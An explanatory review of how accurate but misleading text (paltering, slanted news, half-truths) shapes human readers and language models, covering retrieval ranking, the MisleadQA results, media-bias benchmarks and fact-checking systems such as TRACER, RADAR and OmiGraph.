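# How accurate but misleading text gets past language models' judgement of sources

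## What misleading but accurate text is, and how a model comes to rely on it

A text is accurate but misleading when its individual statements are true and yet lead a reader to a conclusion that the full facts do not support. Such text turns up in advertising, politics, news and science, and large language models (the systems behind chatbots) learn from all of these and quote from them. An invented item from a local newspaper shows how it works:

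> Harbour Café changed hands in April. In May, three customers fell ill. The new owner admits that he shut his last restaurant in 2019.

Every sentence in the item is true, but most readers will wrongly conclude that the new owner's kitchen made people ill. The health office has traced the illness to a stomach virus at the school the three customers' children attend. The owner has run restaurants for twenty years with clean inspections, and he shut the one in 2019 when its lease ended.

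The writer creates the false impression through loaded wording, selection, omission and arrangement. The word "admits" makes an ordinary fact sound like a confession, where "says" would have given the same information. The writer also picks one closure from a twenty-year career and leaves out the health office's finding. Finally, the sale of the café comes directly before the illness in the text, and readers easily assume that when two events are told in a row, the first caused the second.

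Selection and omission overlap, because anyone who picks some facts leaves out others. In practice, they differ in how they can be corrected. Adding one sentence about the virus would fix the omission, but a fair picture of the owner's career needs a different mix of facts, none of them decisive alone. A half-truth is a factually correct claim that misleads because it omits something important. Slant is a consistent lean toward one side, through word choice or the choice of facts.

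### Paltering and lying

Psychologists call the deliberate version paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". It differs from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, in which the deceiver passively lets a mistaken belief stand. In the paper's running example, a buyer asks whether a used car that twice failed to start in the past year has ever had problems. Answering "This car has never had problems" is a lie by commission. Replying that the car drives very smoothly and started without trouble last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit is paltering.

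In one experiment, Rogers and colleagues put 550 online participants in the seller's place and offered them a one-dollar bonus for a sale. Half could choose between the truth and the lie, and the other half could choose between the truth and the palter. The lie had an 80% chance of producing a sale and the palter only 60%, yet 71% of those offered the palter chose it, compared with 55% of those offered the lie. Participants also rated the palter as far more ethical than the lie. But people who find out they were deceived judge palterers about as harshly as liars.

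The same paper includes a survey of 184 executives, of whom 52% reported paltering in at least some of their negotiations and 21% reported lying by commission. These figures call for caution because doubts have arisen about data in other papers by Francesca Gino, one of the five authors. Her collaborators responded by recording who had gathered the data for each joint study. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, the entry for this paper, three of the other four state that she helped collect the survey's data but not the experiments'; the fourth does not know. The car experiment is therefore stronger evidence. It did not test writing for the public, but if its result carries over from bargaining, writers with something to gain will often prefer a misleading truth to a lie.

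Paltering requires intent, and so does deception on most philosophers' accounts. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reviews those accounts and describes an estate agent who truthfully remarks that the parquet shines so that the customer will infer high quality. Deception requires only evidence, offered on purpose, that causes a false belief, whereas a lie requires a statement the speaker believes is false. But a model reading a web page mostly can't see the author's purpose, and a hurried reporter could write the café item with no ill will. The definition of accurate but misleading text therefore depends on its effect on the reader, not on the author's motive.

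Misleading text is hard to identify because every text includes some facts and leaves out others. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) note that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, and give the example of using facts selectively to support a case. To call a text misleading, someone has to know the full facts and compare them with what readers conclude, which is much of why the problem is difficult to measure.

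### What such text does to human readers

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tried to measure the effect for Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines, in a paper published in *Science* in 2024. They assumed that a post has a wide effect only if it both persuades and reaches many people, so they estimated persuasion and reach separately. *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), a press release from Rand's school, MIT Sloan, describes the design. In randomised experiments, the researchers showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories, some from mainstream outlets and some known misinformation, and measured the effect on participants' intention to get vaccinated. One attribute, how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine harms health, reliably predicted that effect. The researchers used these results,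 crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that Facebook users viewed widely in the first three months of 2021, then weighted each link by the size of its audience.

CIDRAP's *Study*, a report from the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service, gives the main estimate. Vaccine-sceptical stories that no fact-checker had flagged lowered the intention to vaccinate by 2.28 percentage points per US Facebook user, 46 times the 0.05-point drop from flagged misinformation. Flagged posts were more persuasive per view, but they drew only 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views. A single *Chicago Tribune* story, headed "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", drew 54.9 million. According to MIT Sloan, the article said the cause of death was uncertain. But the headline connected the death with the vaccine, and most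 people on social media probably read no further.

The ratio of 46 is based on predicted changes in people's stated intentions to vaccinate, not on a count of missed vaccinations. It also compares flagged with unflagged stories, and the unflagged ones may include false stories that fact-checkers missed. If those false stories caused half of the unflagged effect, accurate stories did about as much damage as false ones, not 46 times as much. Even under that pessimistic assumption, a check for false statements would have missed about half of the damage.

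### Two routes into a model

Text reaches a language model through training and retrieval. During training, software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the model slightly better at predicting the next word in a vast collection of documents. The standard objective rewards prediction and does not measure whether an author is trustworthy, so repeated wording in the documents influences the model regardless of who wrote it.

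*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) demonstrates this in a small experiment. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. The police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that independently varied the number (24 or 183) and the legal wording (charges over alleged deliberate fires, or "arrests for arson"). They trained copies of an open model from the Qwen family on these passages, then asked the copies about the fires. Copies trained on the charges wording never asserted that there had been arson arrests. Those trained on the arrest wording did so in 66.7% of answers when the passages gave the inflated number, and in 58.3% when they gave the correct one.

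Someone who checked only the number would have accepted "24 people arrested for arson". The phrase changes a fact as well as the tone, so these passages are borderline examples of accurate text. The samples are also tiny, with twelve answers for each combination, and cover one model and one story. Still, the models picked up the wording's account of the fires separately from the figure.

Retrieval brings in text later, at the moment when a user asks something. The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches passages from a collection or the web and gives them to a model to answer from. In a simple version, software first cuts the documents into passages, short pieces of perhaps a few hundred words. A second model, the embedding model, converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors.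 When a question arrives, it too becomes a vector. The system then computes a similarity score between the question *q* and every passage *d*, commonly the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

It ranks the passages by this score and places the top few in the prompt next to the question. The language model then writes its answer from those passages.

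The score measures relevance. Nothing in the formula depends on the author's record, and a careful report and a slanted one on the same subject can score alike. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe standard systems as ranking by similarity alone and test a simple change: they multiply the score by λ(*s*), a reliability weight for the type of source. On 120 health documents, precision among the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72. But the low-credibility sources in that test were recognisable from labels attached to the documents, and somebody had to decide the weights beforehand. Pages on the open web come with no such labels. (A chatbot that calls a commercial search engine does inherit whatever signals of quality that engine uses, so similarity is not always the whole story.)

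Ranking by relevance can also lead a model to repeat a text's omission in its answer. If a user asks whether Harbour Café makes people ill, the newspaper item matches the question almost word for word. The health office's report concerns a virus at a school and may never name the café. The report therefore scores low and is left out of the prompt, so the model is missing the same information as the newspaper's readers.

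### When true passages cause wrong answers

The fetched passages may disagree with each other or with what the model learned in training. Researchers call either case a knowledge conflict. A model could detect such a conflict, but a misleading passage that is accurate need not contradict a correct one.

In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference with 959 multiple-choice questions, each with three short passages. Suppose a question asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. The correct passage gives the figure for that date. The false passage gives the 2016 figure as the 2015 figure. The misleading passage correctly gives the 2016 figure for 2016, which doesn't answer the question. Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and counted only the questions that a model answered correctly without a passage.

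| Passage shown | Wrong answer, passage alone | Wrong answer, correct passage added |
|---|---|---|
| True, but about something else | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| False | 75.4% | 21.0% |

A true statement led models to abandon a correct answer in more than a quarter of cases, though a false one did so far more often. OLMo-2-13B raises the average with a rate of 72.8%; the other five models average 20.6%. When models were also given the correct passage (right-hand column), the true but inapplicable one did almost no harm, but the false one still misled them. Supplying the missing fact therefore fixes this kind of error, provided that retrieval finds it.

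Warnings to the models were less effective. An instruction to rely only on applicable passages, and otherwise to decline, cut wrong answers from 29.3% to 15.1% when the inapplicable passage was the only one provided. Correct answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models now mostly declined, as instructed. In a separate task on 200 of the questions, the models identified only 62.4% of the true but inapplicable passages as inapplicable, even though each passage stated its date, place or subject. When a model did identify the mismatch, it had still given the wrong answer to the question in 20.3% of cases. The models were fairly small (8 to 32 billion parameters) and answered without reasoning first, so these rates may not hold for the strongest current systems. However, real documents are longer and rarely state their scope so plainly, which could make mismatches harder to identify.

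### Three judgements

A careful reader of the café item makes three judgements, and each of the ten cases below tests a model on one or more of them. The first is whether each statement is true. A fact-checker can settle this sentence by sentence, and would find the item accurate. The second is whether the picture is complete. This takes knowledge from outside the text, which benchmarks of half-truths require fact-checking systems to look for. The third is source credibility, which is how far a source deserves to be believed, judged apart from the particular claim it makes, on grounds such as its past accuracy, its expertise or its stake in the matter. Experiments on what persuades models examine how much weight models give to source credibility.

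The answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. The *Chicago Tribune* is a mainstream newspaper and its headline was true, but it gave an incomplete picture, and a poor source may print a correct figure. Credibility is most useful for deciding whether to investigate further. If the publisher of the Harbour Café item also owns the restaurant across the street, every sentence in the item is still true, but a reader who knows this has good reason to call the health office.

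## Slanted news reports: word choice and choice of facts

The Harbour Café item slants its story with the word "admits" and with its choice of facts. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) studies both methods in real news, using a dataset called BASIL. The dataset contains 300 political news articles from 2010 to 2019, with one report from Fox News, one from the *New York Times* and one from the *Huffington Post* on each of 100 events. Annotators who did not know the outlet marked every stretch of text likely to change a reader's feelings about one of the story's main figures.

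They sorted the spans into lexical and informational bias. Lexical bias comes from the writer's wording, so an editor can usually replace the loaded words and keep the meaning. Informational bias comes from the content itself, when tangential, speculative or background material sways opinion about someone in the news.

The articles' 7,984 sentences contained 1,727 spans of bias, of which 72.3% were informational and 27.7% lexical. Informational bias was more common at all three outlets. Fan and colleagues suggest that journalists consciously avoid loaded language but still include slanted content, whether on purpose or by neglect. Lexical bias clustered in the first quarter of an article, while informational bias could appear anywhere. Nearly half of the informational spans (48.7%) were inside quotations, which let an outlet print an opinion without stating it as its own.

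### One event, two kinds of slant

One set of articles covers the Democratic presidential candidates who called for the release of Robert Mueller's report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. The Fox News article contains both kinds of bias:

| | Lexical | Informational |
|---|---|---|
| What Fox News wrote | The candidates "wasted no time" in demanding the report | Several "sought to gather new supporters and their email addresses" through petitions |
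| What sways the reader | The wording | The decision to include this detail |
| What an editor could do | Write that they demanded it on Friday evening | Cut the detail, or add others to balance it |

A reader can spot the slant in "wasted no time" from the sentence alone. The passage about email addresses has no obviously loaded word and is probably accurate, since online petitions do collect addresses. Fan and colleagues point out that the same detail would be harmless in an article about campaigning. In this article, it implies that the candidates were exploiting the investigation. To notice that, a reader has to know what else the article could have included, either from following the event or from reading other reports of it. When the annotators disagreed about whether a detail was relevant background, they checked the other two articles on the event and treated the detail as relevant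 if another outlet had included it.

Some sentences are harder to classify as biased. In an article about Donald Trump's declaration of a national emergency over the border wall, the *Huffington Post* noted that many of the people crossing since 2014 had been Central American children and families with humanitarian claims such as asylum. The annotators marked this as bias against Trump, although the sentence does not mention him. To read it that way, the reader has to add that these families deserve sympathy, that turning them away is wrong, and that Trump wants a wall. Another editor could reasonably consider the same sentence necessary context.

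Informational bias also includes speculation. For example, the *Huffington Post* wrote that Democrats wanted Mueller's findings "before President Donald Trump has a chance to interfere", which presents a guess about the future as a fact. BASIL doesn't label such speculation separately, so the 72.3% overstates how much of the slant consists of accurate statements.

### Early classifiers

Fan and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to flag biased sentences one at a time. They scored it by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged sentences that the annotators had marked) with recall *R* (the share of marked sentences that the model flagged):

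F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

BERT scored 43.3% on informational bias and 31.5% on lexical bias. Informational bias is nearly three times as common, so a program that flagged every sentence would score about 27% on it and about 11% on lexical bias. BERT beat that baseline by slightly more on lexical bias, so its higher score on informational bias doesn't show that informational bias is easier to detect. BERT also did better on lexical bias (26.0% against 18.7%) when it had to mark the exact words within sentences known to contain bias.

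Even these modest scores were probably too high. Van den Berg and Markert (2020), in *Context in Informational Bias Detection*, noticed that the original experiment had put sentences from the same story into both the training and the test data. When they repeated the test with RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, its F1 on informational bias was 49.9% with stories split this way and 42.2% when all the sentences from a story were kept in the same set.

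They then gave the classifier more context. Adding neighbouring sentences made it worse, perhaps because there was too little training data. Adding the full article raised F1 only to 42.8%, and adding all three outlets' reports of the event raised F1 to 44.1%. This last gain is small because the classifier found more of the biased sentences (49.6%, up from 41.3%) but also raised more false alarms. It improved most on biased sentences outside quotations, where recall rose from 28.3% to 39.1%. A classifier that sees only one sentence can treat quotation marks as a hint of bias, but these sentences lack that hint. Guo and Zhu (2022), in *Modeling Multi-level Context for Informational Bias Detection*, later beat the best previous system by combining neighbouring sentences, the whole article and other outlets' reports.

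### Current language models

Most newer results come from BABE, a set of 3,700 news sentences (4,121 in a later release) that experts labelled as biased or not. In *MABPD*, Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues (2026) compared several systems on 1,000 of these sentences. One was their own pipeline, in which three differently instructed copies of Llama 3.3 70B examine the wording, the evidence and the framing, then debate. A copy's claim of bias counts only if it cites words that appear in the text. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for biased and unbiased sentences.

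| System | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, single copy | 91.0% | 50.8% | not given |
| Qwen-3.5 122B, single copy | 93.5% | 69.9% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, three copies with debate | 88.0% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| MAGPIE, a smaller model trained on labelled bias data | not given | not given | 84.1% |

A single copy of the model was usually right when it flagged a sentence as biased, but it missed many biased sentences. The debate caught most of those with little loss of precision.

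These scores are much higher than those on BASIL, but the task is easier. More than half of BABE's sentences are biased, compared with a fifth of BASIL's. BABE's annotators also judged each sentence without its article, a limitation that *Sentence-level Media Bias Analysis with Event Relation Graph* (2024) finds in nearly all such datasets. BABE therefore mostly tests for slant that is visible within a sentence. When Joshi and colleagues sorted 100 of their pipeline's misses by hand, they attributed 46% to omission and 32% to the selection of sources. I would not rely on the exact percentages, because annotators who saw only one sentence probably could not have recognised an omission unless they already knew the story. On BASIL, *Improved Models for Media Bias Detection and Subcategorization* (2024) reports many false alarms from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo, both now well out of date.

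A broader collection, MBIB, combines 22 datasets into nine tasks. According to *HierBias* (2026), its results show that political bias is much harder to detect than hate speech or gender bias. However, Fettach and De Bie (2026) point out in *BAIT* that the labels in MBIB's cognitive bias task are based partly on the outlet's political leaning. A model could do well on those labels by recognising a publisher's style, without detecting how the article treats its subject.

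Fettach and De Bie instead had two trained annotators read 50 whole articles and mark nine kinds of "trigger", passages likely to set off a mental shortcut in the reader. One example is an expert's title given in place of evidence. This differs from slant toward one side but poses a similar problem, because the annotator has to check whether the evidence appears elsewhere in the article. Six recent models, among them Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, took the same test after seeing ten annotated articles. They scored an F1 of 0.64 to 0.69 at naming the kinds of trigger in an article, close to the 0.75 between the two annotators. The best model scored only 0.22 at locating the passages, against 0.50 between the annotators.

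The errors suggest the models were reacting to vocabulary. On average, they found appeals to authority in 30 articles, while the final labels had them in only 19. In one article with no triggers, all six models flagged a sentence that simply credited a fact to a public health agency. For the three triggers with the most obvious cues (negative words, cited experts and references to the past), only 9.2% of the passages the models marked matched the annotators' passages. However, the models had only one-line definitions, while the annotators had a full codebook and two rounds of practice, so better instructions might close part of the gap.

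### Disagreement among annotators

All of these scores treat the human labels as correct, but people often disagree about slant. In BASIL, two annotators marked each set separately before agreeing on final labels. The overlap between their separate spans, also measured by F1, was 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for the rarer lexical bias. Some of the disagreement was political. Fan and colleagues describe annotators marking a policy they disliked as negative bias, such as a liberal annotator marking a politician's support for an anti-abortion law. Discussion helped the annotators catch such cases.

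Agreement was also low in a larger experiment with untrained annotators. Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021), in *MBIC*, had ten people annotate each of 1,700 sentences and obtained a kappa of 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators with similar politics agreed more often, especially if they were liberal.

Training and comparing articles seem to help annotators agree. For a Chinese counterpart to BASIL, annotators read three articles together before labelling. *Data-Augmented and Retrieval-Augmented Context Enrichment in Chinese Media Bias Detection* (2023) reports a kappa of 0.56 for their labels of informational bias and 0.50 for lexical bias, so they agreed about the choice of facts at least as well as about loaded words.

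Researchers define "bias" in different ways. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, asked 354 Americans to rate news articles for bias from 1 to 6, and varied the definition they saw. On the same 300 articles, the average rating for linguistic bias was 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. Models' ratings varied even more with the definition, with a largest gap of 1.47 points for GPT-4o and 1.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model may therefore score low on a benchmark partly because it applied a different definition than the annotators did.

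In the same experiment, Wessel and colleagues put the effect of raters' political orientation within 0.10 points, averaged across articles from left, centre and right outlets. This shows that neither side saw more bias overall, but it need not contradict the earlier findings. If liberals rated right-leaning articles as more biased and conservatives rated left-leaning ones as more biased, the two effects could cancel in the average.

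### The model's own lean

Language models have political leanings too. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. The models leaned toward left-wing parties, the larger ones most strongly, and the language of the conversation also affected their answers. But the questionnaire measures stated positions, and a model that states left-wing positions might still judge articles fairly.

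There is some evidence that models' own biases affect how they judge news articles. *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (2024) concludes that the effect is significant when models classify articles as left, centre or right. *Media Bias Detector* (2025), which describes a tool that labels news coverage with GPT models, offers a plausible explanation. When the developers asked the model to explain a political label, its explanations drew on associations from training as well as on the article. The model may tie certain issues to one party's agenda, so an article could get a partisan label for its subject alone.

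The size of this effect is hard to determine because the usual standard is human judgement. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) finds systematic differences between how people and models perceive slant, even though, without special training, GPT agreed with human labels better than the other models did. Such differences don't show whether the people or the models are wrong. The 2024 investigation assumes that human labels are unbiased but acknowledges that they may not be.

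### Measuring slant without a neutral text

Some people would say that trying to measure slant is misconceived, because there is no neutral text to compare an article with. On this view, calling an article slanted only means that it differs from the account one would have preferred. People with different politics will disagree about which selection of facts is fair. *Read Between the Lines* (2025), a benchmark of political news in Bangla, describes neutrality in Bangladesh's polarised media as a negotiated position "rather than a natural default".

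I think this is right about verdicts on a single article, but comparing reports avoids much of the problem. Whether one outlet mentions the email addresses and another leaves them out is a plain question of fact, and nobody has to define a neutral article to answer it. Comparison can also remove some of the model's lean. Suppose a model rates two reports of one event, whose slants are *s*₁ and *s*₂, and its own lean shifts every rating by *b*. The difference between the ratings is then

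(*s*₁ + *b*) − (*s*₂ + *b*) = *s*₁ − *s*₂

and the lean drops out. This is why *Media Bias Detector* treats differences between labels on the same event as informative even where single labels are suspect. The cancellation fails if the model is harsher on one side's articles than on the other's, because *b* is then not the same for both reports.

Comparison can show that two reports differ, but not which gives the better picture. A detail that appears in only one report may be slant, or it may be a good reporter's discovery, which the BASIL annotators could mistake for slant by following their rule of thumb. If all three outlets leave out the same fact, comparing them will not reveal it. The tools are also immature. *Unraveling Media Perspectives* (2025) notes that existing systems can group articles by event, but that little research addresses which facts outlets include or omit. A chatbot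 asked to summarise a single article also has nothing to compare it with unless it fetches other reports of the same event.

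## Half-truths: fact-checking systems and the missing context

Automated fact-checking systems look for evidence outside the text they are judging. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the system picks out a claim, retrieves evidence about it, and classifies the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The classification relies on textual entailment. Evidence entails a claim if anyone who accepts the evidence must also accept the claim.

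A half-truth passes this check because the fact it omits doesn't contradict it. The health office's report is compatible with every sentence in the Harbour Café item, so a system could retrieve the report and still correctly classify each sentence as supported. The report undermines only the conclusion that the new owner's kitchen made people ill, and the system never tests that conclusion because no sentence states it.

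### A benchmark built on PolitiFact's ratings

To measure this weakness, Tang and colleagues built PolitiFact-Hidden, a set of 14,994 political claims checked by the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. PolitiFact rates claims on a six-level scale that takes completeness into account. As Tang and colleagues describe it, a "True" claim is both accurate and complete, while "Mostly True" and "Half True" claims are correct but lack context. They merged the six ratings into three labels:

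| PolitiFact's rating | Label in the benchmark | Claims in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 93 |
| Mostly True, Half True | Half-True | 406 |
| Mostly False, False, Pants on Fire | False | 1,501 |

The test claims date from 2020 to 2025, and the training data excludes claims from that period. For each claim, the systems receive the paragraphs of PolitiFact's article that present the evidence, but not those that explain the ruling.

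The benchmark divides this evidence into presented evidence, which the claim states or clearly implies, and hidden evidence, which is relevant but left out. Each claim also has an "intent", meaning the unstated message that a reader is likely to take from it. Hidden evidence is critical if it would significantly change how plausible that message is. If *C* is the claim, *Z* the message and *H* an omitted fact, *H* makes an accurate claim misleading when P(*Z* | *C*, *H*) is much lower than P(*Z* | *C*).

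GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did most of the labelling, and people checked samples. In a sample of 50, they agreed with 88% of its decisions about presented and hidden evidence.

### Rechecking a claim with TRACER

Tang and colleagues also built TRACER, an add-on that reviews an existing fact-checking system's verdict, particularly when it is "True". Their main example is a politician's claim that unemployment has fallen to its lowest level in half a century and that this shows the administration's policies are working. An ordinary system finds the official figure and labels the claim "True".

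TRACER first separates presented from hidden evidence, using a classifier that gets 94% of these decisions right. It then infers the message, in this case that the economy is doing well across the board. The third stage determines which hidden evidence is critical:

| Evidence | Relation to the claim | Critical? |
|---|---|---|
| The unemployment rate fell to 3.5%, the lowest in 50 years | Presented | – |
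| Most new jobs were part-time or gig work without benefits or security | Hidden | Yes |
| Few people were in the labour force, and the figure left out many who had given up looking for work | Hidden | Yes |
| Hospitality and retail added many jobs | Hidden | No |

To make this last distinction, a language model lists assumptions that the message depends on. For the unemployment claim, one might be that the new jobs offer secure work. TRACER then prompts the model to choose whether the message would become more likely, less likely or neither if that assumption were false. The model outputs a letter for its choice and doesn't calculate a probability. If the assumption matters, TRACER searches the hidden evidence for sentences that support or contradict it. An entailment model helps with this search, so entailment now applies to the assumptions behind the claim as well as to its wording.

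Finally, a language model receives the critical evidence, the argument for the message and the original system's justification, and gives a new verdict. The verdict on the unemployment claim changes from True to Half-True. If TRACER finds no critical hidden evidence, the original verdict stands.

This example is fairly easy because the politician says outright that the policies are working. One claim from the test set, "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher," only implies its message. Bills had risen, so a fact-checking system called HiSS labelled the claim True. TRACER inferred that the speaker was blaming Obama's policies, found evidence that electricity prices had risen faster under George W. Bush, and changed the label to Half-True.

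### Results on half-true claims

Tang and colleagues tested TRACER with two systems. HiSS splits a claim into smaller claims and checks them one by one. The other uses chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to reason step by step before it answers. Precision, recall and F1 below are for the Half-True label alone, so recall is the share of the 406 half-true test claims that a system found. The first row gives the scores of a program that labels every claim Half-True.

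| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim labelled Half-True | 20.3% | 100% | 33.7% |
| Chain-of-thought | 45.0% | 63.8% | 52.8% |
| Chain-of-thought with TRACER | 48.5% | 79.3% | 60.2% |
| HiSS | 53.7% | 37.9% | 44.4% |
| HiSS with TRACER | 55.3% | 66.8% | 60.5% |

TRACER mainly improved recall. Based on the percentages, HiSS found about 154 of the half-true claims on its own and about 271 with TRACER, while its false alarms rose from about 133 to 219. Nearly half of its Half-True labels were still wrong with TRACER. Even so, three of the four other systems in the comparison had F1 scores no better than labelling every claim Half-True would give.

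Part of the 16-point gain for HiSS comes from its low starting score on GPT-3.5-turbo, the model used in this test. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Debating the Unspoken*, later ran HiSS on GPT-4o-mini, where TRACER raised its F1 from 51.2% to 61.5%. Scores with TRACER end up near 60% in all of these tests, so the gain depends on how well the original system did.

Tang, Wang and Tung also added TRACER's parts to HiSS one at a time. Inferring the message raised the half-true F1 from 44.4% to 50.9%, and listing its assumptions raised it to 61.2%. But treating every assumption as important caused more false alarms, which lowered the average F1 across the three labels from 64.7% to 61.7%. Testing whether each assumption matters raised that average to 65.7%, with almost no loss in the half-true F1.

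These results come from models that are now well out of date. A current model might detect critical omissions more reliably, or its training data might already include the missing facts.

### What PolitiFact's journalists had already done

TRACER did not have to find the missing facts itself. In the utility bills example, a journalist had already thought of comparing the two presidencies, looked up the figures and stated the result in a sentence. TRACER had to select that sentence and identify it as important. This is useful, but working out which comparison to make is often the harder part of a fact-checker's job. The articles may also reveal part of the answer, since a journalist who considers a claim misleading will probably devote much of the article to what the claim leaves out.

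By definition, a half-truth omits something that significantly changes its message. But the benchmark's Half-True label also covers claims rated Mostly True, some of which may need only a minor clarification. If a system correctly judges that the missing detail is harmless and labels such a claim True, the answer counts as an error.

The test set also contains just 93 claims that are both accurate and complete, under 5% of the total. These are the only ones that show whether a system wrongly flags such claims, and HiSS with TRACER scored an F1 of only 46.6% on them. Since there are so few, at least 126 of the roughly 219 claims that the system wrongly labelled half-true must be ones that the benchmark labels False. The half-true score therefore depends heavily on telling half-truths from falsehoods, although the main difficulty with accurate but misleading text is telling it from accurate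 text that doesn't mislead. Overall accuracy is no more informative, since labelling every claim False would score 75%, compared with 81.9% for HiSS with TRACER.

### Searching for the missing fact

*Debating the Unspoken* tests a system, RADAR, that has to retrieve its own evidence. RADAR gives the same evidence to three copies of a language model. One copy, the "Politician", makes the best case for the claim, and another, the "Scientist", looks for missing or selectively presented context. After up to three rounds of debate, the third copy, the "Judge", gives the verdict.

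With PolitiFact's evidence, RADAR scored 61.1% on half-true claims, about the same as HiSS with TRACER. With 20 passages retrieved from a fixed collection of 41,952 documents, its score fell only to 56.5%. A single copy of the model without debate scored 41.5% with retrieved passages. So debate can make up for some of what retrieval misses, at least when the collection is limited and probably contains the missing fact.

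RADAR's half-true F1 rose from 41.8% with one passage to 61.5% with 20, on a sample of 150 claims with 50 for each label. Labelling every claim in this sample Half-True would score 50%, which is better than RADAR did with one passage.

RADAR scored only 23.8% on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the open web. It's hard to say how much of this drop comes from the evidence, because the labels differ too. AVeriTeC's closest label to Half-True is "Conflicting Evidence/Cherry-picking", which also includes claims on which the sources disagree.

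Two other systems look for omissions in social media posts by comparing them with news reports from the preceding days, much as readers compare reports to notice informational bias. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first of these, OmiGraph. It retrieves similar news reports, and a language model compares each part of the post with each part of the reports and describes what the post leaves out and why. A neural network uses these descriptions to classify the post as real news or misinformation. OmiGraph improved all nine detectors the researchers combined it with. For BERT, trained on the same posts, it raised the average F1 over the two classes from 71.1% to 75.3% in English and from 78.5% to 84.1% in Chinese.

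However, OmiGraph's improvement may have little to do with finding facts that were really missing. When a language model made up the missing context instead of taking it from the news, the system still scored 74.2% in English, keeping nearly three-quarters of the gain over BERT. The model's training data may have included the relevant background, or the extra text may have helped the classifier in some other way.

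The labels can't settle this because they record only whether a post is misinformation, not whether it misleads by omission. In the paper's case study, a post accuses Chicago officials of adopting a policy of "protecting criminal aliens who prey on their residents". OmiGraph flags the omission of the city's plan to sue the Trump administration over a threat to the city's funding. That background is relevant, but the post would hardly be accurate even if it were included.

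The second system, Latent Causal Void, writes out the missing fact. For each sentence in a post, a small Llama model reads up to three news articles from the previous week and states one fact from each article that the sentence leaves out. *Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 78.6% in English and 88.7% in Chinese, compared with 76.1% and 85.9% for OmiGraph. When the researchers replaced the written facts with plain links between posts and articles, the scores fell by about three points, so the content of the facts seems to help.

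These comparisons need some caution because Li and colleagues copied OmiGraph's scores from its paper instead of rerunning it. The 80.8% accuracy they report for their own system in English also doesn't match its F1 scores for the two classes, which imply an accuracy of about 78.7%.

More importantly, the English posts average only about 1.4 sentences, so almost any news article will contain facts that a post lacks. Latent Causal Void has no separate step for deciding which of those facts are critical. Real news also leaves things out. When Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the omissions in 1,000 articles, real news more often simplified complex issues, while misinformation more often left out comparative figures and opposing views. Both systems also search only news published before the post, so neither could find a health office report published a week later.

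### Recognising that an omission matters

A system can have the missing fact and still give the wrong verdict. One claim in the RADAR experiments is that the boxer Wladimir Klitschko auctioned his 1996 Olympic medal to raise money for Ukrainian children. He did, but in 2012, and a reader could easily connect the auction with the war that began in 2022. When the debaters were an ordinary advocate and critic, the critic gave the date and said that linking the sale to the war was misleading. The judge still ruled the claim True because it was factually accurate. When the debaters had the Politician and Scientist roles instead, the verdict was Half-True.

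These roles also did better in a wider comparison on retrieved evidence, with an average F1 of 62.3% against 56.4%. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that RADAR can also make the opposite error, when its critical agent raises minor objections to a true claim and pushes the verdict to Half-True. Every statement leaves something out, so a model instructed to look for omissions can always find one.

*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives models the complete story, so that recognizing missing context is tested separately from searching for it. The researchers collected 6,000 news previews, each a headline and an image, along with the full articles. Previews matter because people share over 75% of links without opening them, according to figures Li and colleagues cite. Two language models described what a reader would conclude from the preview and from the article, then judged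 whether the difference was large enough to make the preview misleading. Li and colleagues kept only the cases on which both models agreed. Half of the previews in the test set are misleading, and human annotators confirmed more than 94% of the set's labels.

| Model | Precision on misleading previews | Recall on misleading previews |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89% | 42% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with reasoning | 69% | 71% |
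| Qwen3-VL-235B | 96% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, with reasoning | 80% | 76% |
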